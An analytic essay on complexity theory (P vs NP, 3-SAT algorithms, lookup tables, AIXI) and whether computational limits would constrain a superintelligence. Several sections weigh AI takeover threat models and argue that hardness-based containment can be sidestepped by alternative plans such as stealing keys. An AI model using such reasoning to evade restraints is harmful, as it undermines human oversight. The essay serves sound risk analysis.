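# Possible and efficient computation: whether complexity limits make a superintelligence less dangerous

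## Possible and efficient computation

Computability theory is the study of which problems a machine can solve at all, and computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory and other resources it needs to solve them. Alan Turing, Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and others founded computability theory in the 1930s. Complexity theory came later, as computers spread from the 1960s on and their users found that almost every problem they cared about was solvable in principle, but many were impractical to solve.

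Some problems can be solved in principle but not in a practical amount of time. This distinction has become part of a debate about superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms humans, including large organisations of them, across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers argue that such a system would face the same computational limits as everyone else and would therefore be far less dangerous than people fear. Others think those limits wouldn't stop it from doing the things that would make it dangerous. Terms like "efficient" and "intractable" are easy to misuse in this debate because they have narrower meanings in complexity theory than in ordinary speech.

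### Turing machines and the cost of imitation

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. The model has unlimited tape and time, but there are still problems no Turing machine can solve. The best known is deciding, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

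Turing also showed that one fixed machine can simulate any other. It reads a description of the other machine and that machine's input from its tape, then follows the description rule by rule. Such a machine is called universal, or Turing-complete. The course text of MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015) describes it as the essence of the programmable digital computer in mathematical form. A laptop is universal if someone keeps adding memory, and so are some idealised language models.

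Universality does not limit how long a computation takes. The extra steps or memory that one machine needs to imitate another are its simulation overhead. A machine with one tape can imitate a machine with two, but a run of T steps may become about T² steps, because a single head has to travel back and forth between the positions of the two heads. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that theorists mostly tolerate this overhead because details such as the number of tapes change the exact time or memory a problem requires, but almost never change whether that amount is polynomial or exponential. More drastic choices, such as using a quantum machine in place of a classical one, can change the running time by an exponential factor at most. Such a change does not affect what is computable, but it may determine whether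 an answer arrives soon enough to be useful.

### P, NP and their neighbours

Complexity theorists measure how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with n, the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists usually use polynomial time as the formal criterion for "efficient". For example, multiplying two n-digit numbers by the grade-school method takes about n² steps. Exponential time grows like 2ⁿ, so each additional unit of input doubles the running time.

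P is the class of problems, such as sorting a list, that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems, such as Sudoku, whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time, however long they take to find. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, and Aaronson finds an early statement of it in a letter that Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Turing and Church had shown that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Gödel asked about a smaller problem, whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can settle that by trying every string of that length, but with n = 1,000 there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ends. If P equalled NP, a machine could find any proof of reasonable length in a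 reasonable time, which would for practical purposes revive the hope of mechanising mathematics.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for all of them. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that are also in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses, such as "A or not-B or C", that each have at most three literals and must all be true. Factoring whole numbers also looks hard, but there is strong evidence that it is not NP-complete.

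PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. PSPACE contains NP, which contains P. Almost all researchers believe that the three classes are different, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE.

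These classes all concern the worst case, meaning the resources needed for the hardest input of a given size. An algorithm's average case, its typical performance on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, can be quite different. To sort n items, the common algorithm Quicksort takes about n² steps on its worst inputs, while merge sort never needs more than about n log n. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that Quicksort is still usually faster. Its weakness becomes serious when an adversary chooses the input, such as an attacker trying to overload a server.

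Accepting an approximation, an answer provably or measurably close to the best one, can also reduce the computation needed, because closing the last fraction of a per cent can take more computation than everything before it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that researchers have solved the travelling salesman problem exactly for as many as 85,900 cities, and that by 2007 they had found a route within 0.0474% of the optimum for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities.

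A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs, and most cryptography needs at least one. A familiar candidate is multiplying two large primes. Multiplication is quick, but the fastest known method for factoring an n-digit product on a classical computer takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, according to Aaronson. When he wrote, most internet cryptography relied on this conjectured gap. A proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself establish that one-way functions exist, because they must be hard to invert on typical inputs, not just in the worst case.

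### What growth rates leave out

Aaronson acknowledges an obvious weakness in equating "polynomial" with "efficient". An algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, yet the exponential one is clearly preferable in practice. The polynomial algorithm becomes faster only when the input size n exceeds roughly 3 × 10¹³. Theorists accept the definition anyway, partly because polynomial algorithms stay polynomial when they call one another, and partly because the algorithms people find rarely have running times like these.

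3-SAT is a better example because its numbers are realistic. Exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ assignments of true and false to n variables. PPSZ, named after the initials of its four inventors, is a much better method. It goes through the variables in random order. If some small set of clauses forces a variable's value, PPSZ uses that value; otherwise it flips a coin. It repeats this process until a run succeeds. Each forced variable removes a coin flip, which halves the number of runs needed. In the classical analysis of formulas with a single solution, a variable is forced with probability at least 2 − 2 ln 2, or about 0.614. That leaves around 39 coin flips per 100 variables, so PPSZ needs about 2 to the power 0.386n runs, or 1.307ⁿ.

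Progress on that base has been very slow. Hertli's *3-SAT Faster and Simpler* (2011) extended the single-solution bound to all 3-SAT formulas, using a slightly modified PPSZ, with a base that rounds up to 1.308. Jiang and Cai's *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* (2026) proved a bound of 1.307031578ⁿ for the original algorithm, where the previous analysis gave 1.307031594ⁿ. At 100 variables, this lowers the bound by about one part in a million. Jiang and Cai also noted the general belief that no subexponential algorithm exists. OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed in October 2026 to have overturned that belief with an AI model, but independent review was still being organised when The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) was published.

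The table compares the methods at 100 variables, on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. It includes a very simple algorithm by Schöning, which takes a random walk through possible assignments, and a hypothetical n³ algorithm. Each run of PPSZ or of the random walk counts as one step, which understates how long both take.

| Method | Steps at n = 100 | Time | Gain from a million times more computing power |
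|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, 2ⁿ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years | 20 more variables |
| Schöning's random walk, (4/3)ⁿ | 3 × 10¹² | 52 minutes | 48 more variables |
| PPSZ, 1.307ⁿ | 4 × 10¹¹ | 7 minutes | 52 more variables |
| Hypothetical n³ algorithm | 10⁶ | 1 millisecond | inputs 100 times as large |

Multiplying the hardware by a given factor adds a fixed number of variables to the largest problem an exponential method can solve, and for exhaustive search that number is small. A better algorithm helps more. Going from exhaustive search's 2ⁿ steps to PPSZ's 1.307ⁿ multiplies the reachable size by about 2.6 for any amount of computing power, so the power that exhaustive search needs for 100 variables would take PPSZ to about 259. Since both methods are exponential, knowing only that a method is exponential doesn't tell us whether it would solve a 100-variable problem in seven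 minutes or 40 trillion years.

The seven-minute estimate is optimistic, however, because the bound that Jiang and Cai prove ignores polynomial factors, and one run of PPSZ can be slow. If the algorithm looks for forced values in sets of three clauses, and the formula has 400 clauses, there are about ten million sets to test for each variable and up to a billion tests in a run. At that rate the job takes more than ten thousand years. The proof also requires the sets to be "sufficiently large", and the time for a run rises steeply with their size. Clever programming would shorten the job a great deal, because running time also depends on constant factors, which vary with the programmer and the hardware and are not included in the exponent. An exponential-time algorithm can therefore be preferable in practice to a polynomial-time one, as Alan Perlis, a pioneer of programming languages, used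 to say.

How hard a problem is in practice depends on which inputs turn up, and their size alone is a poor guide. *Complexity no Bar to AI* observes that programs routinely solve planning problems translated into SAT, which can have millions of variables and clauses. A search taking 1.307 to the power of a million steps would be beyond any machine, but these formulas have structure that a solver can exploit. Structure can also make a formula harder to solve. Aaronson gives the example of a formula stating that 1,001 pigeons fit into 1,000 holes with no hole shared. A person sees at once that this is false, while the SAT solvers available when he wrote would take an exponential number of steps trying arrangements.

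For practical purposes, then, the relevant question is often whether a computation fits within the time, money and hardware available for the cases that actually come up, regardless of its growth rate.

### The lookup table

The best-known example of a mind that is possible but would take too many resources to build comes from the philosophy of mind. In 1950 Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge could not tell it from a person in a typed conversation. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that would pass this test without any intelligence. Its programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's contributions make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. When the judge replies,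 it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. Block wrote that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit it showed would be its programmers'.

Block roughly estimated how big the table would be. There are something like 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He assumed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful and that an hour's conversation contains 100. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) made a more careful calculation in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowing the judge up to 85 words at a time from a vocabulary of 10,000, plus some invented words and punctuation. He got about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at a single turn. The observable universe has a volume of about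 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, so the table for one turn would not fit even if each entry took up only one cubic Planck length, which is far smaller than any particle. McDermott put the total for 50 exchanges at 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. Multiplying out his own figures gives nearer 10¹⁸⁴⁰⁰, but the table would be far too large for the universe either way.

Block did not much mind. His target was the idea that intelligence simply consists in behaving intelligently, and against a claim about the meaning of a word, a logically possible counterexample is enough. He also wondered whether tricks for saving memory might bring the machine within the laws of physics. McDermott doubted it, and his example shows what a real saving involves. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and asks for the name later. The pure table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, for Fred, for Michio and for every other name,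 with nearly everything below repeated each time. A program with one storage slot for the name needs a single branch. But a program that has slots, and rules for when to use them, is already turning into something other than a table, and McDermott argued that nobody knows how to shrink the table seriously without doing real research on language and knowledge. (He also disputed the toaster. For all the argument shows, he thought, the table could be an "optimized" form of an intelligent program, with the same claim to a mind.)

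The lookup table needs a huge amount of memory, but if its rows are well arranged, finding the right one takes very few steps, so the table is efficient if only running time counts. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021), a reply to Aaronson, describes the same trade-off, in which enough memory reduces computing or inferring to a minimum. But physics limits memory as well as time. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber used the age of the universe to calculate the longest test such a machine could pass, and found that the limit is even shorter after allowing for the time its parts need to communicate.

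Aaronson used the same table to answer some opponents of AI, notably the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued from theorems about computability that no machine could match a human mathematician. Aaronson allowed a generous 10²⁰ bits for any conversation that could matter and observed that a table of all such conversations, though far too large for the universe, is finite and therefore computable. So computability theory cannot rule out a machine that passes the test. An opponent has to claim instead that every program able to pass would need astronomical resources, or, in a variant Aaronson credits to the mathematician Gil Kalai, that a modest program exists but finding it would take astronomical resources. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for the first claim and no prospect of a proof, since nobody has yet proved even that P differs from NP.

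A related argument goes further, in reply to the philosopher John Searle's claim that a program could pass Turing's test without understanding anything. Searle's critics answered that he was inviting people to picture something like the giant table. They argued that a compact, efficient program that passed would be different, because explaining its small size and speed would require supposing that it represents abstract concepts, learns and reasons. Aaronson found this extremely interesting but did not commit himself on whether efficiency could make the difference between having a mind and lacking one. His more modest conclusion, which is enough here, is that anyone who says a machine cannot do what a person does, and means the behaviour rather than the inner life, has to address quantities such as the program's size and speed.

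### Three readings of one claim

Block had already noticed that quantities can enter in more than one way. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, had written that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. Block considered whether requiring an intelligent system to avert the explosion would disqualify the lookup table, and replied that "avert" is ambiguous. A system might avoid the explosion altogether, using methods for which the computation required never grows exponentially. Or it might use methods for which it does, and postpone the explosion by working on tasks short enough for its resources to suffice. He suggested that human minds may work in this second way.

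The statement that a superintelligence needs polynomial-time reasoning has a similar ambiguity, with one more meaning besides:

- (a) It must finish the cases it meets with affordable resources.
- (b) Its cost must grow polynomially over all cases of a task.
- (c) It must solve NP-hard problems in general in polynomial time.

A system can satisfy (a) without (b). If it only ever meets 3-SAT formulas of at most 100 variables, a well-engineered exponential algorithm may be enough. It can also satisfy (b) without (a). An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but it already needs about 10³⁰¹⁰ steps at n = 2. Reading (c) is by far the most demanding. Because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-hard problem gives one for every problem in NP, a system on an ordinary computer could meet (c) only if P equals NP. Meeting (b) also requires P to equal NP if the task is NP-hard,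 but not if the task is sorting or multiplication.

If P and NP differ, a theorem that a task is NP-hard is direct evidence against (c), and against (b) for that task. To draw a conclusion about (a), we also need to know how large the cases are, whether they resemble the worst cases, how good an answer has to be, and what computing resources the system has.

Reading (b) has a further difficulty, which Aaronson raises about Turing's test. A growth rate only makes sense for a task whose inputs can keep getting larger, such as formulas or lists of cities. Human conversation has a finite length, and Aaronson thought it unclear whether the test means anything when extended without limit. Persuading a committee or planning a burglary has no obvious input size either, and someone would have to define one before anyone could say how fast the computation it needs grows.

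## The arguments that computation limits superintelligence, and the replies

The theory of computation is the basis for two arguments that a superintelligence would be less formidable than many people fear. The universality argument is that all general-purpose computers can compute the same things, so no machine could have a thought that is beyond humans in principle. The hardness argument is that the problems worth solving are intractable for everyone, so even the cleverest machine could not get far ahead of humans.

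### The argument from universality

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be understood. He gave his reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *David Deutsch*. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A human brain is a universal computer. Apart from limits of speed and memory, it can run any program.
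2. Whatever a machine thinks, some program produces the thought.
3. People can raise their own speed and memory to the level of any other thinker, because they can use whatever technology the other thinker uses.
4. So no machine can think anything that a human in principle could not.

One objection is that some concepts may require specialised parts of the brain. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might grasp things humans never will, just as humans grasp quantum mechanics and apes don't. Deutsch replied that a part of the brain specialised for a concept, or even for love, could only be another computer, exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial part that computed the same signals would do the same job, so a person born without the natural part could be given the artificial one.

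Premise 3 is the weak point. Patel doubted that people can expand their memory and speed so easily, and Deutsch granted that nobody could solve many travelling salesman problems within the age of the universe. An essay on the Oxford Martin School's website defends the possibility of human-level AI on the same grounds, but only claims that a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object "provided it is given enough time and memory".

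The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) based an objection on that condition in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He wrote that all computation is equivalent given infinite memory and time, but that no real computer has either, and a difference in time is often a matter of life and death. He concluded that only something very like human tissue could think in a very human way in real time, and that silicon minds would therefore be alien to people, not above them. But this doesn't follow. One ordinary computer can usually imitate another with polynomial overhead, and how much that slowdown matters depends on the two machines. Any difference in speed could also favour silicon. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that is like a human mind but answers faster, which he called the easiest AI mind to imagine.

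A thought experiment in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, shows that an ability that exists in principle may be of little use in practice. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years could perhaps come to understand human civilisation. No such ant has existed, and a real ant dies of old age long before it makes any real progress. Even the imaginary ant's understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant, and Gwern asks how the ant came to be set up to use them well. Deutsch can answer that humans, unlike ants, already know how to use notebooks and computers, which is a fair reply about what humans could eventually understand.

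Deutsch may be right that humans and machines have the same range of possible thoughts, but the slower side could still lose every contest in which time matters, so his argument does little to settle the question of danger. Suppose a machine works out in an afternoon a plan that a team of people would need ten years to follow. The team could understand the plan in principle, but the machine would carry it out before they did. Deutsch's remedy is for people to use the same technology to think equally fast. This works only for people who own enough of that technology and have learned to connect it to their own thinking before they need it.

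### The argument from hardness

The hardness argument is a more promising source of reassurance because it directly concerns time and memory. It dates back to at least 2005, when Mikko Särelä quoted a version by Phil Goetz in *Re: Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), a message to the superintelligence mailing list SL4. Goetz held that more intelligent thinking comes from adding layers of abstraction or more knowledge, and that either makes the computation needed for reasoning grow exponentially with the number of things reasoned about. He concluded that an AI with a tenth or a hundredth of a human's computing power would not outthink people, or would do so only "very, very slowly".

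Goetz's premise counts against his conclusion. If each additional thing to reason about doubles the computing power required, an AI with a hundredth of the computing power can handle only about seven fewer things. The steep growth therefore keeps a small AI from being much worse than a human, just as it keeps a large one from being much better. Another member, Chris Paget, objected that the brain might be using less than 1% of its theoretical computing power, in which case an AI could make up the difference by optimising itself. Särelä thought the answer depended on which problems an AI would need to solve. Many interesting ones are NP-hard, but if they have good, fast approximations, taking away computing power "does not really help that much".

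Later versions of the argument focused on particular tasks that improving an AI would involve, such as laying out circuits and managing memory. The general forms of these problems are NP-hard, so according to the argument, a system would struggle to improve itself unless P equals NP.

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, makes the most recent and most confident version of the argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He argues that fears about superintelligence rest on a word nobody can define. No theorem limits what "intelligence" can do, he says, whereas hardness has a definition and applies to every possible program for a problem, however clever. He concludes that engineers who want to restrain an AI should build the obstacles out of hard problems, as cryptographers do. Even if they don't, he thinks hard problems are so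 common in nature that AIs "will probably find themselves boxed in one way or another", just as people do. He concedes that nobody has proved P ≠ NP, and that he has no exact way to apply the methods of cryptography to AI safety.

Adams is right that a careless story about superintelligence can start by giving the machine unlimited computing ability and then discuss only how it would act on the physical world. But his comparison with people is less reassuring than he intends. He mentions hydrogen bombs and weaponised pathogens as the terrors of a previous generation. The people who developed those weapons faced the same computational limits, and they did not need fast algorithms for hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem.

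Adams doesn't spell out how hardness would keep the consequences of AI small. Gwern did, in a reconstruction that fills the gaps left by earlier writers such as Ramez Naam, who argued that each step of self-improvement gets harder. In slightly shortened form, Gwern's eight steps are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in difficult complexity classes, such as NP or harder.
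2. An agent can solve such tasks only when the problem is small.
3. If so, the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. The real-world reward for solving a slightly larger problem is only slightly greater.
5. The long-term consequences of slightly greater rewards are themselves small.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term consequences.
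7. If each AI has only small long-term consequences, all AIs together will too.
8. So AIs will have only small long-term consequences in total.

Gwern accepts the argument's logic and disputes its premises, but the logic also has gaps. NP contains P, so many problems in NP, such as checking whether a list is in order, are easy even for enormous inputs. Steps 1 and 2 therefore make sense only if they are about NP-hard problems. Step 1 also covers only "most" tasks, while step 8 covers all consequences. If one task in a hundred is tractable and that task is dangerous, the conclusion fails even though step 1 is true.

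### Exact answers to the hardest cases

A proof that a problem is NP-hard applies to algorithms that must give the exact answer for every input. An agent in the world can usually drop some of those requirements. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists several options besides the approximate answers and typical inputs already discussed. An agent can give up generality. Sorting by comparing items takes about n log n steps, but if the items are whole numbers in a limited range, a program can put each one straight into its place, in about n steps. An agent can also rerun a randomized program until the chance of an error is smaller than the chance of a cosmic ray upsetting the hardware. Randomness is probably the least important of these options. It is useful in practice, and the PPSZ algorithm for 3-SAT depends on it, but few theorists expect it to turn an exponential problem into a polynomial one.

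Changing the problem probably matters more for questions about danger. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a human worker, so the owner paints lines or barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always locate itself. Gwern quotes a saying often attributed to John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Someone who cannot predict how a committee will vote may still be able to choose its members.

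Defenders of the hardness argument reply that for some NP-hard problems, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard. One example is the problem of posting as few guards as possible at the junctions of a building so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. A simple method is to pick a corridor with no guard at either end, put guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor is covered. The corridors picked this way share no junctions, so any arrangement needs a separate guard for each, and the method never uses more than twice the minimum number. Theorists have proved that guaranteeing an answer within 1.3 times the minimum is NP-hard. If the Unique Games conjecture is true, guaranteeing anything noticeably better than twice the minimum is NP-hard too.

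Other NP-hard problems are much easier to approximate. One of Adams's examples is packing a bag with the most valuable set of items it can carry. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can get within 1% of the best value, or within any other margin the user chooses. So knowing that a task is NP-hard doesn't tell us whether a nearly perfect answer can be found efficiently. Even the theorems about guards and corridors concern the worst buildings anyone could design, and the buildings people actually guard may be easier.

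*From AGI to ASI*, a report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) on how AI might develop beyond human level, calls negative results of this kind "somewhat vacuous in practice". In its example, no superintelligence will play provably perfect chess, because that would require an exhaustive search through a vast tree of possible games, but heuristics produce very strong play with a tiny fraction of the computation. A useful negative result would have to identify tasks that are hard to solve exactly and also have no good approximate solutions. Genewein and colleagues think current theory is much weaker on this question, and that for many problems the only way to learn how good an approximation that needs little computation can be is to find it and run it. Their view is persuasive where a nearly right answer is nearly as good as the right one, but less so where a nearly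 right answer is no use, as with a password.

### How far ahead the best agent can get

Step 3 is about the gap between the best agent and the rest, and constant factors can widen that gap. Gwern observes that optimised code and specialised chips can be several orders of magnitude faster, and infers that an agent with both could handle inputs several times larger.

That is right when the running time grows as a low power of the input size. But in an exhaustive search for a 3-SAT solution, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time, so step 3 is close to true for problems that require exhaustive search.

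The same is true of Gwern's point that the hardness argument treats an agent's computing power as fixed, when a powerful agent could get more. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, has been growing about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. Even if an AI could put all of that into an exhaustive search, the search could handle only 33 more items.

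But the hardness argument works only if step 3 holds for the tasks that decide who prevails, and in those tasks agents compete with each other, not with the theoretical optimum. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson making this point. If P ≠ NP, he wrote, the limit plausibly applies to human brains as much as to electronic computers. Robots presumably wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time to defeat humanity. They would only need to be smarter than people, with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution has given us. Aaronson added that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

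Aaronson's point means that we can infer little about the gap between competitors from a limit that applies to all of them, though it doesn't establish that machines will have the better heuristics. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems are so complex that people who can work on them need never fear for their jobs, and he cited chess and Go as the most impressive achievements of machines so far. Gwern replied that chess and Go have the same kind of difficulty that Myhrvold expected to protect mathematicians' jobs.

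### What a small advantage is worth

Steps 4 and 5 are claims about the world that no theorem in complexity theory supports. Where competitors are close together, a small improvement often brings a large reward. A runner who is faster by a fraction of a second gets the gold medal, and a shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent gains a great deal if better planning removes the last 1–2% of waste. In other tasks, a slightly better answer is worth only slightly more, so step 4 holds for some tasks but not others.

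Small advantages can also accumulate, as Gwern illustrates with chess. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the best program of 2016, Komodo, was rated 3358. The standard formula, 1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)), gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. (The formula printed in the essay omits the "1 +" and would give an impossible 15.5, but the result Gwern reports is correct.) Gwern then calculates that Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

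That figure is right if Komodo wins each game with probability 0.94, loses otherwise, and each game is independent of the rest. But 0.94 is an expected score, which counts a draw as half a point, so the probability of winning a game may be lower. For example, the score could mean 90% wins, 8% draws and 2% losses. In that case Komodo wins about 99.9% of matches, ties about one in a thousand, and loses roughly one in 6,500, so counting draws strengthens the example slightly. The rating gap is a bigger source of uncertainty, because chess programs get their ratings mostly from games against other programs, while Carlsen got his from games against people.

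In Gwern's example, however, the small advantages are in individual chess moves, of which a game has dozens, rather than in whole games. If there are no draws, a player who wins 55% of games wins a five-game match only 59% of the time, and a 101-game match about 84% of the time. Whether a slight advantage becomes decisive depends on the number of rounds, and on whether the loser of the early rounds can keep playing, learn and recover. A war or a market may have many rounds, while someone attempting a single break-in may have only one.

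Gwern's example outside games is the brain. By his figures, humans have 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and each additional neuron presumably added less than the one before. Humans still remade the planet and drove many other species to extinction. This is good evidence that small returns to extra computation can go with enormous consequences, though it can't show how much of humans' impact came from neurons. Elephants have 267 billion neurons by the same figures, and humans also had hands, language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

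Step 7, that many small effects make a small total, is false in general, and it fails especially badly for digital minds. Gwern notes that if engineers could run faithful copies of human brains on computers, the copies would be no better at NP-hard problems than the originals, but there could be billions of them, each ready to work immediately. Producing a world-class human Go player, by contrast, takes millions of children and more than 15 years of training. The tenfold yearly growth adds little to an exhaustive search, but Genewein and colleagues calculate that a decade of it would let developers run billions of copies of today's AI systems for each one they can run now, more than there are people on Earth. They leave open how much more a large group of such systems could do than a single one, and on which tasks.

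### Plans that nobody could carry out

Gwern correctly says that the argument fails if any one of these premises is false, but its conclusion might still be true for a reason unrelated to NP. Kelly, for instance, thinks that no amount of intelligence will cure ageing without many slow experiments.

If the usual conjectures are right, complexity theory can, in Gwern's words, "demonstrate that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". Genewein and colleagues agree, and list complexity among the limits on any superintelligence, along with the speed of light, the energy that computing requires and the time that physical experiments take. They add that nobody can predict from such a list whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

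The limits apply more easily to a plan than to an agent. If a plan requires the exact solution of a large problem with no exploitable structure, it fails whoever attempts it. A story in which an AI takes over the world by computing the perfect response to everything its opponents might do relies on such a plan, and Adams is right to reject it. But the agent can look for a different plan. Cryptography, the example Adams wants engineers to follow, shows how much this matters. Gwern lists ways in which the US National Security Agency defeats encryption. One attacks the hard problem, using the agency's large computing resources to factor certain very commonly used numbers. Most of the others, such as intercepting computers in the post and stealing keys, don't require solving it.

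## Ideal reasoners that no machine could run

Mathematicians have defined a reasoner that is the most capable possible on one formal measure of intelligence. Ray Solomonoff published its method of prediction in 1964, and in 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended that method to an agent that chooses actions, called AIXI. Both need unlimited computation, so no computer can run either. Researchers have since worked out how much computation the nearest computable versions would need, and what would have to be true of computation for an efficient version to exist.

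### Prediction with every possible program

Solomonoff wanted to predict the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols so far, whatever process produced them. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, treats every computer program as a possible explanation and gives shorter programs more weight. The total weight of a sequence of bits x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

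where |p| is the length of the program in bits. M(x) is also the probability that a universal machine prints x, possibly followed by more, if coin flips supply its program. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the share of the weight belonging to programs that print a 1 next.

Suppose the data are "01" repeated ten times. One program, 20 bits long, prints "01" forever. Another, 30 bits long, prints "01" ten times and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) times the weight, so between these two the method assigns a much higher probability to 0 than to 1 as the next bit. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program drops out of the sum.

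If some d-bit program simulates the true source of the data, the method's sum includes that program with a weight of about 2^(−d). The method therefore gives any sequence at least about 2^(−d) times the probability that the true source gives it. As a result, over the whole sequence, however long, the predictor loses at most about d bits compared with someone who knew the source, where losing one bit means giving half as much probability to what happened. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) derives this guarantee from that inequality alone, for a version of the method with a time limit. If a 1,000-bit program simulates the source, the average loss over a million predictions is at most about a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

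No algorithm can compute M(x) exactly. A program that has printed half of x and then run for a billion steps might print the rest on its next step, or never, and no general procedure can determine which. A computer can raise its estimate of M(x) towards the true value by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close the estimate is.

A string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, is uncomputable too. If a program could calculate it, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeded a million bits. But that longer program would itself be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) point out in their survey, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, that even estimating Kolmogorov complexity is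 uncomputable in general.

### AIXI

AIXI uses the same weighting to choose actions. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, where an environment is a rule for how the world responds to actions and what reward it gives. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward over its whole future, averaged over those environments. Hutter and Shane Legg turned this average into a measure of intelligence, on which an agent π scores

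Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ,

where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. It need not be the best agent in any particular environment. Where the reward is always behind the left-hand door, an agent built to turn left will beat AIXI until AIXI has learned which door to use.

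Even AIXI has to learn from evidence, and Genewein and colleagues use it to mark a limit on how much any intelligent system can learn from given data. This limit would still apply if computing power were unlimited.

### What the computable versions cost

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes Hutter's computable substitute, AIXItl, which runs every program of at most l bits for at most t steps before each action and uses the best output. There are about 2^l such programs, so each action takes time of order t × 2^l. To find the best output, the agent compares the programs' estimates of their own future reward. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, it accepts only programs with a proof, of limited length, that their estimates are never too high. Searching for these proofs adds a set-up time that grows exponentially with the maximum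 proof length.

Hutter's first paper on the subject, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, applies a similar bounded agent to chess. The agent outplays any brute-force program that searches through moves and replies for time t, provided the agent has time 2^l × t, where l is the program's length in bits. If the program is 1,000 bits long and takes a second per move, the agent needs about 10³⁰¹ seconds per move to be sure of matching it.

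Levin search solves a narrower kind of problem, in which a proposed answer is quick to check. As described in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002), it runs all programs side by side and gives a program of length l a share 2^(−l) of the running time, so a 10-bit program gets about one step in a thousand. It checks every answer and stops at the first correct one. If some program of length l takes T steps to produce a correct answer and have it checked, the search finishes within 2^l × T steps.

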